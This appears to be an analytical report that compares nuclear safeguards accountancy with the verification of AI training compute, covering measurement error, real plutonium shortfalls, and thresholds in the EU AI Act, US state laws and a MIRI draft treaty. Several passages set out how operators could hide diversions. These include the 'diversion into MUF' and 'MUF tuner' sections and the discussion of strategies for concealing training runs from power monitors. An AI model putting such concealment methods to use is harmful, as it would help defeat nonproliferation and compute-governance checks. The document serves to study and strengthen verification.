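This implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and a σMUF of about 75 kg. The alarm threshold would be about 123 kg. If someone took 8 kg over the year, a single bomb's worth, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

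The IAEA knew it could not meet its goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants. According to Lyman, it had adopted a relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on E, the amount that measurements could realistically detect. This goal did not appear in the inspection criteria the agency issued in 1991 or in its 2001 glossary. Lyman notes that some saw the omission as a tightening of standards, but suggests that it could also have been a way to hide how poor the agency's detection capability was.

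IAEA staff have since acknowledged the problem openly. In a 2017 paper, Bonner and colleagues, four of the five of whom worked at the agency, wrote that plants with a large throughput cannot get σMUF down to the level needed. In their example, a plant that processes 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5% has a σMUF of half a significant quantity. If someone removed one significant quantity gradually over a year, the test would catch it only about 64% of the time. Rokkasho's design throughput is about ten times that of the plant in the example.

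Measurement has probably improved since 1990, though it is hard to say by how much. The IAEA still listed 1% for reprocessing plants in 2001, which Lyman took as perhaps the best sign that there had been little progress. The 2022 glossary lists the same figure. But the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) explains that the agency based these figures on what operators could achieve in the 1970s and has not revised them since. The unchanged 1% is therefore weak evidence about current instruments.

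For that purpose the IAEA and outside experts maintain a separate set of figures, the international target values. The agency first published them in 1993, building on a European list from 1979, and has updated them several times. Each value gives the random and systematic error that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve in a single measurement of a given type of material by a given method. Analysts estimate the values from more than 30 years of paired results, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material, and a group of specialists then reviews the estimates. The values are not legal requirements. No target value covers a whole plant, so an analyst would have to derive one by combining the values for every measurement in the balance, as in the calculation of σMUF above.

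Kuperman and colleagues report that Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, believed in 2006 that even an overall measurement error of 0.7 to 0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. At a throughput of 8,000 kg, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be 184 to 211 kg, more than 20 significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would require an error of about 0.03%. The remaining options are to calculate the material balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period, and to add other safeguards such as cameras, seals and short-notice inspections.

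### Diversion into MUF

An operator who knows σMUF can use it to hide a diversion. In "diversion into MUF", the operator removes some material but falsifies no records, so the accounts show a smaller closing stock. The operator hopes that inspectors will attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

At the hypothetical plant, an operator who took 8 kg in this way would avoid triggering an alarm about four times in five, even with the 5% threshold. The operator could instead take the material and leave the records showing a full container. The books would then balance perfectly, but an inspector can discover the theft by measuring that container.

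The operator can also adjust the books to lower MUF. Suppose the operator takes 30 kg in a year when the measurement errors cancel out. MUF would be 30 kg, well over the threshold. If the operator then records a fictitious 15 kg as discarded with liquid waste, removals go up by 15 kg and MUF falls to 15 kg, which raises no alarm. The glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" if nobody has verified them. Other examples are losses attributed to radioactive decay and corrections to earlier records. Waste is especially convenient because it is hard to measure. The IAEA's standard figure for the error in closing a balance at a separate waste store is 25%, compared with 4% for scrap and 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

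Inspectors can look for small repeated thefts by adding up MUF over several periods, but this works much better when measurement errors are random than when they are systematic. Suppose the operator of the invented plant takes 8 kg a year for five years, or 40 kg in total. If each year's errors are independent, σMUF over the five years is 10.5 × √5 = 23.5 kg, and the chance of an alarm on the total is about 52%, up from 19% in a single year. If the same bias persists throughout, the error grows as fast as the theft, and the chance stays at 19%.

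### What lay behind some real shortfalls

The figures in this part come from Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He argues that current safeguards on plutonium plants are inadequate. Kuperman and colleagues repeat most of the figures and add a French case, but Lyman co-wrote their paper, so it isn't an independent check.

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in Japan made mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium powders. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that a lot of powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. PNC and the US laboratory at Los Alamos built a system to measure this powder in place from the radiation it gave off, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

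By 1994, MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, a 15% uncertainty came to about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that a significant quantity had gone elsewhere. It wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public that year. The company then shut the plant down, recovered the powder and replaced the equipment, at a cost of $100 million. Taking the equipment apart was the only convincing way to show that most of the plutonium had stayed in the plant. In November 1996, PNC announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

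The plant's steadily growing MUF suggested that random error was not the cause, because random errors would have gone in both directions. However, a slow theft would have looked much the same as a slow build-up of powder.

Scrap at the same site posed a similar problem. In the mid-1990s, press reports estimated that it contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was impure, and the available detector could measure the worst of it only to within 10 to 50%. If the error averaged 10%, it would be 15 kg on 150 kg of plutonium, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 49 kg, or six significant quantities, and above. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would reduce the stock of mixed scrap and make it more uniform, so that samples would give a reliable result. Lyman found little public information about the programme's outcome.

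**Tokai, reprocessing.** The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different kind of discrepancy. Its spent fuel came with an estimate of the plutonium inside, and the plant then measured how much was actually there. In January 2003, Japan said that the cumulative difference since 1977 was 206 kg, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later it revised the unexplained part to 59 kg:

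| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Japan resolved most of the difference by recalculating it, without recovering any plutonium. Lyman questioned how anyone could know the amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste and cladding. The IAEA's glossary also lists discards to waste and radioactive decay as possible MUF tuners. That doesn't mean Japan used them to hide anything, and Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA has never accused the country of intending to divert material. But the reliability of the recalculation depends on the measurements behind it. The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1% of the plant's total, about the error expected from the IAEA's standard figure if the bias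 had persisted throughout.

In 2002, inspectors from Euratom, the European safeguards agency, found an "unacceptable amount" of material unaccounted for (MUF) at a French mixed-oxide fuel plant in Cadarache. About two years later, Euratom accepted the explanation that the inspectors' and operators' measurements had differed and that the records of some old material were poor.

The plant closed in 2004. Its former operator, Areva, estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. In 2009, after two weeks of cleaning, the French Atomic Energy Commission said that workers had collected 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The plutonium was still in the plant, but Areva's estimate had left out as much as 31 kg of it. If someone had taken that amount before the clean-up, nobody would have expected to find it.

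In February 2005, the annual figures for the Sellafield site in England showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, about three and a half significant quantities. Lyman attributes this to the site as a whole, and the 2014 paper to its mixed-oxide fuel plant. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd, said the figure did not mean that any material had left its plants, and that its accounting methods were internationally recognised as best practice. Neither paper reports that anyone later found the plutonium or traced the cause.

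A few months later, the public learned of a large leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant on the same site. A pipe feeding one of the tanks used to measure incoming material had broken, and 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities.

The loss grew for about eight months before anyone noticed. Several of the plant's safety indicators were not working, and the first warning came in March 2005, when BNFL's own safeguards department found an anomalous difference between the amount of material that should have arrived and the amount the plant had measured. It took another month to confirm that the material had leaked.

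Accountancy at Thorp picked up a loss that the safety systems had missed, but it did so very late. The goal for separated plutonium was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. BNFL's review said that the accounts were designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in close to real time. Lyman found this baffling, because in 2001 BNFL and Euratom staff had jointly written that "near real time" accountancy was fully operational at the plant. Euratom also had access to the operator's accounts and ran its own statistical tests on process data, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had noticed the leak any sooner.

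### Is a large MUF evidence of theft?

BNFL's defence of the 29.6 kg is partly right. Measurement error will sometimes cause an honest operator of a large plant to report a shortfall of several significant quantities, and at other times an apparent gain.

The 29.6 kg figure alone can't settle the argument, because Lyman doesn't give σMUF for the site. The figure would exceed a 5% alarm threshold only if σMUF were below about 18 kg. It would be unremarkable at a plant with the error Miller assumed for Rokkasho, but at the invented plant it would be almost three standard deviations from zero, and inspectors would want an explanation.

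Critics reply that a measurement error large enough to explain a missing 30 kg could also hide the theft of 30 kg. Kuperman and colleagues argue that no one can rule out diversion or theft until the source of a MUF is identified. Inspectors who report a possible theft may well be raising a false alarm, but if they wait until they are sure, they may miss the deadline for a timely warning. Lyman objects largely to this delay. The glovebox dispute at Tokai took more than two years to resolve after it became public, and Lyman attributes such standoffs partly to the IAEA's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations.

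A MUF within the expected error can still be evidence that material is missing. Sandia National Laboratories suggests comparing how likely a given MUF would be under two hypotheses. At the invented plant, a MUF of 15 kg is about 2.8 times as likely if 15 kg is missing as if nothing is. An inspector who had put the chance of such a theft at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 1 in 360. That evidence is too weak to justify accusing an operator, but it is a reason to look in the gloveboxes.

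## How precisely computation can be measured

A compute auditor can count chips almost exactly and measure chip-hours closely, but can estimate the number of operations only roughly. Most of the error comes from estimating how much of the chips' capacity was used.

### Chips and chip-hours

Inspectors could start counting chips straight away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. Unless chips are counterfeit or hidden, the count should have no error, as is the case for sealed fuel assemblies.

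Errors in chip-hours come mostly from dates and from deciding when a chip is active. If an auditor had every chip's arrival date in the invented cluster wrong by one day, the total would be off by 2.4 million chip-hours, or about 1.1%. Electricity meters can help, and good ones are precise. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter with an accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range to check the power readings of a machine with four Nvidia H100 chips.

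Idle chips use electricity too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, drew between 63 and 96 watts while idle, depending partly on what it had just been doing. Any power threshold for calling a chip "active" would therefore misclassify some hours. The auditor could instead count every hour a chip had power as available, and leave the operator to show which hours were idle.

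### Utilization

The auditor needs to know the utilization to convert chip-hours into operations. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the software uses it. The invented cluster would perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 1% utilization and 7.0 × 10²⁶ at 90%.

Knowing the type of workload narrows the range considerably. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives 20 to 60% as typical for training language models. The top of that range is still three times the bottom, which for the cluster means 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

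Counters inside the chips can measure utilization more directly. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combine two of them on Nvidia chips. One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are busy. These circuits do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI. The other gives the clock speed:

utilization ≈ share of cycles busy × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

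If the circuits are busy in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilization is about 40%.

The Nvidia team tested this on matrix multiplications, for which they knew the exact number of operations. After they corrected for some padding that the chip adds to matrices, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true utilization in at least 95% of tests for every chip and number format they tried. If utilization is 40%, an error of 2 points is 5% of the computation.

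The estimates were less accurate for real training jobs. Across 608 jobs, utilization estimated from the counters differed from the figure reported by the training software by an average of 6.2 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the mean utilization of about 25%. The differences largely cancelled out, giving a mean of 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software. They were also smaller for large jobs, which matter most to an auditor. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average difference in each size group was between 0.3 and 4.1 points.

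Some of the largest discrepancies came from the software. One job on 288 chips had a reported utilization of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The software overstated the size of parts of the model, so it counted about three times as many operations as it should have. Correcting the error lowered the reported figure to 18%. If an auditor accepted an inflated count like this, the declared run would appear to account for about three times as many chip-hours as it should, so an honest programming error could hide a gap in the compute balance.

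A different weakness of the counters is that they belong to the operator. Ansari notes that software built into the chip can access them, and that their designers meant them to find faults, not to resist tampering. An auditor can therefore rely on the accuracy measured in Nvidia's tests only if the operator is honest.

### From electricity to operations

A power meter outside the chip avoids this problem, because the operator's hardware and software don't produce the reading. The auditor then has to convert the measured energy into a number of operations.

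Many of the published measurements come from sensors on the chips' circuit boards. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) reports that these are usually accurate to within a few percent. But Nvidia's standard tool for reading them samples only about 25% of the running time on recent chips and so under-reports energy, according to earlier work by Yang cited in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026). *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that the readings are typically averages, taken at a low sampling rate, although Nvidia introduced instantaneous readings in 2023. Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so they used the 5% tolerance that Nvidia had documented for much older chips. External meters are more accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware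 Simulation* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and are hard to extend to large clusters.

Even a 5% error is small compared with the error in the conversion. On the A100, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. One kilowatt-hour could therefore pay for anything between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Kimpson and colleagues separated the causes:

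| What varies | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times |
| The values of the numbers being multiplied | 1.9 times |
| Where on the chip the data sits | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage, which changes with clock speed | About 1.5 times (estimated, not measured) |

Data location had little effect because these tests involved a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data. The team expects a much larger effect for workloads that spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory.

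The uncertainty is much smaller if the auditor knows the number format. For 16-bit arithmetic, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a factor of two. This is about the same as the difference between a run at 30% utilization and one at 60%.

### Model operations and hardware operations

Even a perfect count of the operations a chip performed might not match an honest declaration, because chips often do the same calculation more than once. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes some data, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed.

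Model operations count each necessary calculation once, while hardware operations also include repeated calculations. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a training step takes three times as many as the forward pass alone. Repeating the whole forward pass raises this to four times, so full recomputation adds about a third to the operations in a training step.

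Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. Both figures are correct. The increase is more than the usual third, so some work must have been repeated more than once. If the invented cluster's 40% utilization refers to hardware operations, the run takes 10.4 million chip-hours. An auditor who divided the declared 10²⁵ by the same hourly output would expect 6.9 million and find 3.5 million unexplained. Readings from a counter or a power meter could be much the same if the developer had done no recomputation and had instead run 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work.

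Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in a real case. The software for a video and image model training on 256 chips reported 26% utilization, but the chips' counters showed 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including this repeated work raised its figure to 33%.

EU rules use model operations in this respect. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers need not include recomputation done to save memory in their training compute (European Commission, 2025). The developer in the example would therefore report 10²⁵ FLOP, which is exactly the threshold for extra duties, instead of 1.5 × 10²⁵.

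### The EU's 30% margin

The same guidelines let developers choose how to estimate training compute, provided that in their "best judgement" the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A report of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within this margin if the true figure is between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵. A run reported at anything above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be over the threshold.

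Developers can start from the hardware, as the Thomson report did, or from the model. For many large language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Erben and colleagues applied this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. They got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

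The two methods agree less closely when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, and can then differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare them anyway and treat an implausible mismatch, such as a more than tenfold difference, as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. This would catch a wildly false report, but not one that gave half the true figure.

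A margin of 30% seems reasonable for self-reporting, since developers sometimes have to estimate their compute before training is complete. But the margin has no stated probability, so an auditor can't treat it as a standard deviation or use it to work out how often honest developers would exceed it. It is also smaller than the effect of full recomputation, so an auditor comparing a reported figure with the chips' counters would need to know how much work the chips had repeated.

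### Three ways to estimate the declared share

In an appendix to their 2025 study, Baker and colleagues describe three options for closing a compute balance with sensors outside the chips. All three depend on a separate check that the declared work took place. They differ in what the auditor measures and has to assume.

**Option A is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently.** As in the earlier compute balance, the auditor converts declared operations to chip-hours by dividing them by a chip's peak hourly output times an assumed utilization. Both the declared operations and the utilization count only model operations. The largest error comes from estimating the highest utilization an operator could have achieved. For the earlier declared run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the table shows what happens if the operator actually achieved 40% utilization (50 million chip-hours) or 60% (33 million).

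| Utilization the auditor assumes | Chip-hours accounted for | Left unexplained if the operator achieved 40% | Room for other work if the operator achieved 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 million | None | 17 million |
| 50% | 40 million | 10 million | 7 million |
| 60% | 33 million | 17 million | None |

Assuming high utilization protects the auditor but leaves honest operators with hours they cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilization achievable in practice from similar workloads and theoretical models of the hardware, while avoiding a large overestimate. The verifier could also help slower operators reach that level. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, possibly to a rival, but expect the gains to be limited because training runs commonly achieve around 50% utilization already.

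The auditor also needs the correct peak rate. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit one, so the auditor has to confirm which format the run used. The chip's matrix circuits have a maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz, compared with 1,980 MHz for the rest of the chip, and using the higher figure would overstate the peak by 8%.

**Option B: infer hardware operations from power.** Here the auditor estimates everything the chips did from the energy they used:

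hardware operations = energy used × operations per joule

The auditor then works out how much of this the declared work explains:

hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × allowed ratio of hardware to model operations

The ratio is a cap on recomputation. At a cap of 1.33, a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP would account for at most 1.33 × 10²⁵ hardware operations. If the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, the remaining 1.7 × 10²⁴ would be unaccounted for, and the operator would have broken the cap. With a cap of 1.5 the run would balance, but an operator who did no recomputation could perform 5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations without exceeding the cap. A cap of 1 would prevent this, but it would make training considerably less efficient. It suits inference better, because inference has no backward pass and normally no recomputation.

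The largest error is in operations per joule. Baker and colleagues thought it might be possible to model this accurately for any given workload. The later A100 measurements don't contradict that, but they show that accuracy depends heavily on knowing the workload. An auditor who doesn't know it faces the 25-fold range.

An auditor could not apply the strictest versions of both options to training at once. Option A assumes the operator trains as efficiently as possible, which usually involves some recomputation, but a cap of 1 allows none.

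**Option C: match each workload's physical signature.** The auditor again counts chip-hours, but accepts those that show the expected pattern of power use or data traffic:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose signature matches verified declared work

This avoids estimating utilization, but the auditor must work out what the declared work should look like on that hardware, either by running it on similar chips or by modelling it. The largest error is misclassification, because undeclared work may resemble declared work by chance or by design. Scher and Thiergart thought classifying work from power alone would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though easier if the auditor could temporarily see the code.

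In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Later that year, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which many chips repeat the same step together. In simulations of a data centre whose declared work was inference, the method caught at least 96% of training runs at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took two readings a second. The simulated operator did not try to hide the training.

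The team then simulated eight ways of hiding training, and only one evaded the method. The strongest form of that strategy concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, the strategy also required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data and cover only the hiding strategies the team thought of. The method also detects only whether training is happening, not how much computation it uses.

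### Worst-case bounds

Most measurement error at a plutonium plant has physical causes that an operator cannot adjust at will. Reference materials and the IAEA's target values therefore give inspectors some basis for assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and for calculating σMUF.

Parts of compute measurement could work the same way. Technicians can calibrate a power meter, and they can use a matrix multiplication of known size as a kind of reference material for a utilization counter, since they can calculate how many operations it needs. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3%.

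But an operator can choose the utilization, the number format and the amount of recomputation. Suppose an auditor has records of 1,000 honest training runs, with an average utilization of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If utilization is normally distributed, only about 2% of runs would exceed 50%. That figure is of little use for judging an operator who has good engineers and wants spare chip-hours, because such an operator would be trying to exceed 50%. The auditor has to estimate the highest achievable utilization, and past averages are only a rough guide to it.

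Kimpson and colleagues calculate this kind of worst case for power meters. They measure the range of each quantity that the meter cannot reveal, then assume the values that leave the most room for undeclared work. The uncertainty about energy limits how much extra computation could go unnoticed, and the time that declared work leaves free limits how much could fit. The bound is the smaller of these two limits, expressed as a share of what the chip could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

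| What the auditor knows or assumes | Undeclared work the meter cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Any undeclared work resembles one of two AI workloads that the team measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was running throughout, so its background power use was never that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

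The first figure exceeds 100% because undeclared work could use a format in which the chip performs twice as many operations per second. The figure may be too pessimistic, since perhaps no real workload combines all the worst values. In an actual test, the team matched the energy of an honest run while doing undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity, so the true worst case for such a meter is between 41% and 116%.

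The lower figures depend heavily on conditions such as a confirmed clock speed. Outside auditors have no deployable way to confirm it, and without that confirmation, repeating the work would leave the bound at about 100%. The team measured only one chip model and could not vary its clock speed, which would probably have widened the ranges. They did not give a bound for a whole data centre.

Worst-case bounds also add up faster than independent statistical errors. If ten clusters each have an independent standard error of 5 million chip-hours, the errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is 5 million × √10, or about 16 million. If 5 million is instead the most that an operator could hide at each cluster, an operator running all ten could hide up to 50 million.

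## How large a diversion must be detected

Whether the error in a compute balance is small enough depends on how much hidden computation would matter. Nuclear inspectors have an official figure for this, the significant quantity, but compute auditors have only legal thresholds and proposals that differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

### The IAEA's significant quantities

The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each type of nuclear material, which is roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Its inspectors aim to establish that nobody diverted that much from a plant during a balance period, whether all at once or in many small amounts.

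| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These amounts include an allowance for the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose while converting it to metal and shaping the parts. They are not the same as critical masses, which are the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

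They also depend on how much work remains before the material can be used in a bomb. A bomb-maker can use plutonium or highly enriched uranium directly, but would first have to enrich low-enriched uranium further or irradiate thorium in a reactor. The standard changes rather abruptly at the boundary between the two uranium categories. Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity by the low-enriched standard. Further enrichment would turn it into 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which is about three significant quantities by the highly enriched standard.

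The system of numerical goals dates from 1977, when an IAEA advisory group proposed values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argues that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are not technically defensible and should be about eight times lower. That would mean roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. The argument rests on the group's estimates of how much material a weapon needs:

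| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, high skill | Highly enriched uranium, low skill | Highly enriched uranium, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |

The IAEA's values are higher than every figure in the table. Its 8 kg of plutonium is about right for an unskilled state that wants a 20-kiloton bomb and loses a quarter of its plutonium in the process, but far too high for a skilled designer who would accept one kiloton. Since the official definition is based on what cannot be excluded, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, provided that their estimates are sound.

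But a lower value would not make a loss easier to detect. At the hypothetical plutonium plant, measurement error alone has a standard deviation of 10.5 kg. If 1 kg went missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. To detect that loss reliably, the plant would need to reduce that standard deviation to 0.3 kg. At large plants, a lower value would mainly show how much inspectors depend on cameras, seals and other measures besides accountancy.

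### Candidates for a compute threshold

Nobody has yet officially set how much hidden computation an auditor must be able to detect. The nearest equivalents are thresholds that lawmakers and researchers have written, often for other purposes.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the lowest already in law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that New York also uses 10²⁶ and includes later training as well as the original run. Both states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

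A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval. The draft describes these limits as best guesses. They were set low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been over the limit.

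Baker and colleagues intend their verification methods for work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for multiple months. With chips like those in the invented cluster, that could mean anything from 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (2,000 chips for two months) to 6 × 10²⁵ (9,000 chips for six months). They give no exact number because they worry that it would wrongly suggest that some specific quantity is known to be especially significant. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and small differences in computation tend to make small differences in a model's performance.

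The table shows how long the whole invented cluster would take to reach each threshold at 40% utilization.

| Source | Threshold | What it triggers | Time on the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ operations | Status as a frontier model | 29 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | 2.9 days |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips for multiple months | Verification | Roughly 1 to 16 days |
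| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 7 hours |
| Scher and colleagues, existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | 10²² FLOP | Reporting and approval | 4 minutes |

The figures are not strictly comparable because each source counts operations differently. The EU excludes some recomputation, for example, while the MIRI draft counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total.

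The draft's lower limit for existing models resembles the IAEA's distinction between plutonium and thorium. A developer who already has a capable model needs less computation to produce a dangerous one, just as a state that has plutonium needs less material and work to make a bomb than one that has only thorium. A compute auditor might therefore need several detection goals, depending on which models the operator already has.

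The amount to detect may also be smaller than the legal threshold. An operator who openly declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs only another 10²⁵ of hidden training on the same model to reach 10²⁶. A cheat could also split hidden work between a known data centre and a secret one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of check at half the overall limit.

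Very low thresholds would cover ordinary consumer hardware. The MIRI draft would require any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The limit is low so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so the limit is equivalent to about 50 gaming cards. Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own so many. But confirming that nobody had assembled a few dozen gaming cards would be far more intrusive than inspecting large data centres.

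### What the invented cluster could hide

The invented cluster performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Suppose the auditor's estimate of that total has a standard error of 5%, all of it shared between the chips, perhaps because every meter has the same bias. Suppose also that the auditor knows the declared work exactly. The standard deviation of the balance is then

σ = 0.05 × 3.1 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

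As with missing plutonium, an auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a hidden run with 95% probability only if it is at least 3.29σ, which here is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator could probably hide a run at the EU's threshold but not one at the state laws' threshold.

| Hidden run | Share of the cluster's output | Chance of an alarm, 5% shared error | Chance of an alarm, 1% shared error |
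|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% | 16% | 94% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The result would be very different if each chip had its own independent 5% error. Each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the period, so its error is about 1.6 × 10²⁰. Adding up 100,000 chips multiplies that error by √100,000, or about 316, and

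detection limit = 3.29 × 316 × 1.6 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 300 times lower than the limit with a shared error, even though the error on each chip is the same size in both cases. The chips in a cluster are likely to be the same model with the same type of meter, so much of the error would probably be shared. Installing more meters of the same type would barely help. To detect a diversion of 10²⁵ FLOP reliably, an auditor would have to reduce the shared error to about 1%, for example by calibrating the meters against a better instrument.

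For the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the shared error would have to be about 0.1%. The draft does not depend on a balance that accurate, because US and Chinese inspectors would be at the facility to approve any run above 10²² FLOP, check its code and look for prohibited uses of the chips.

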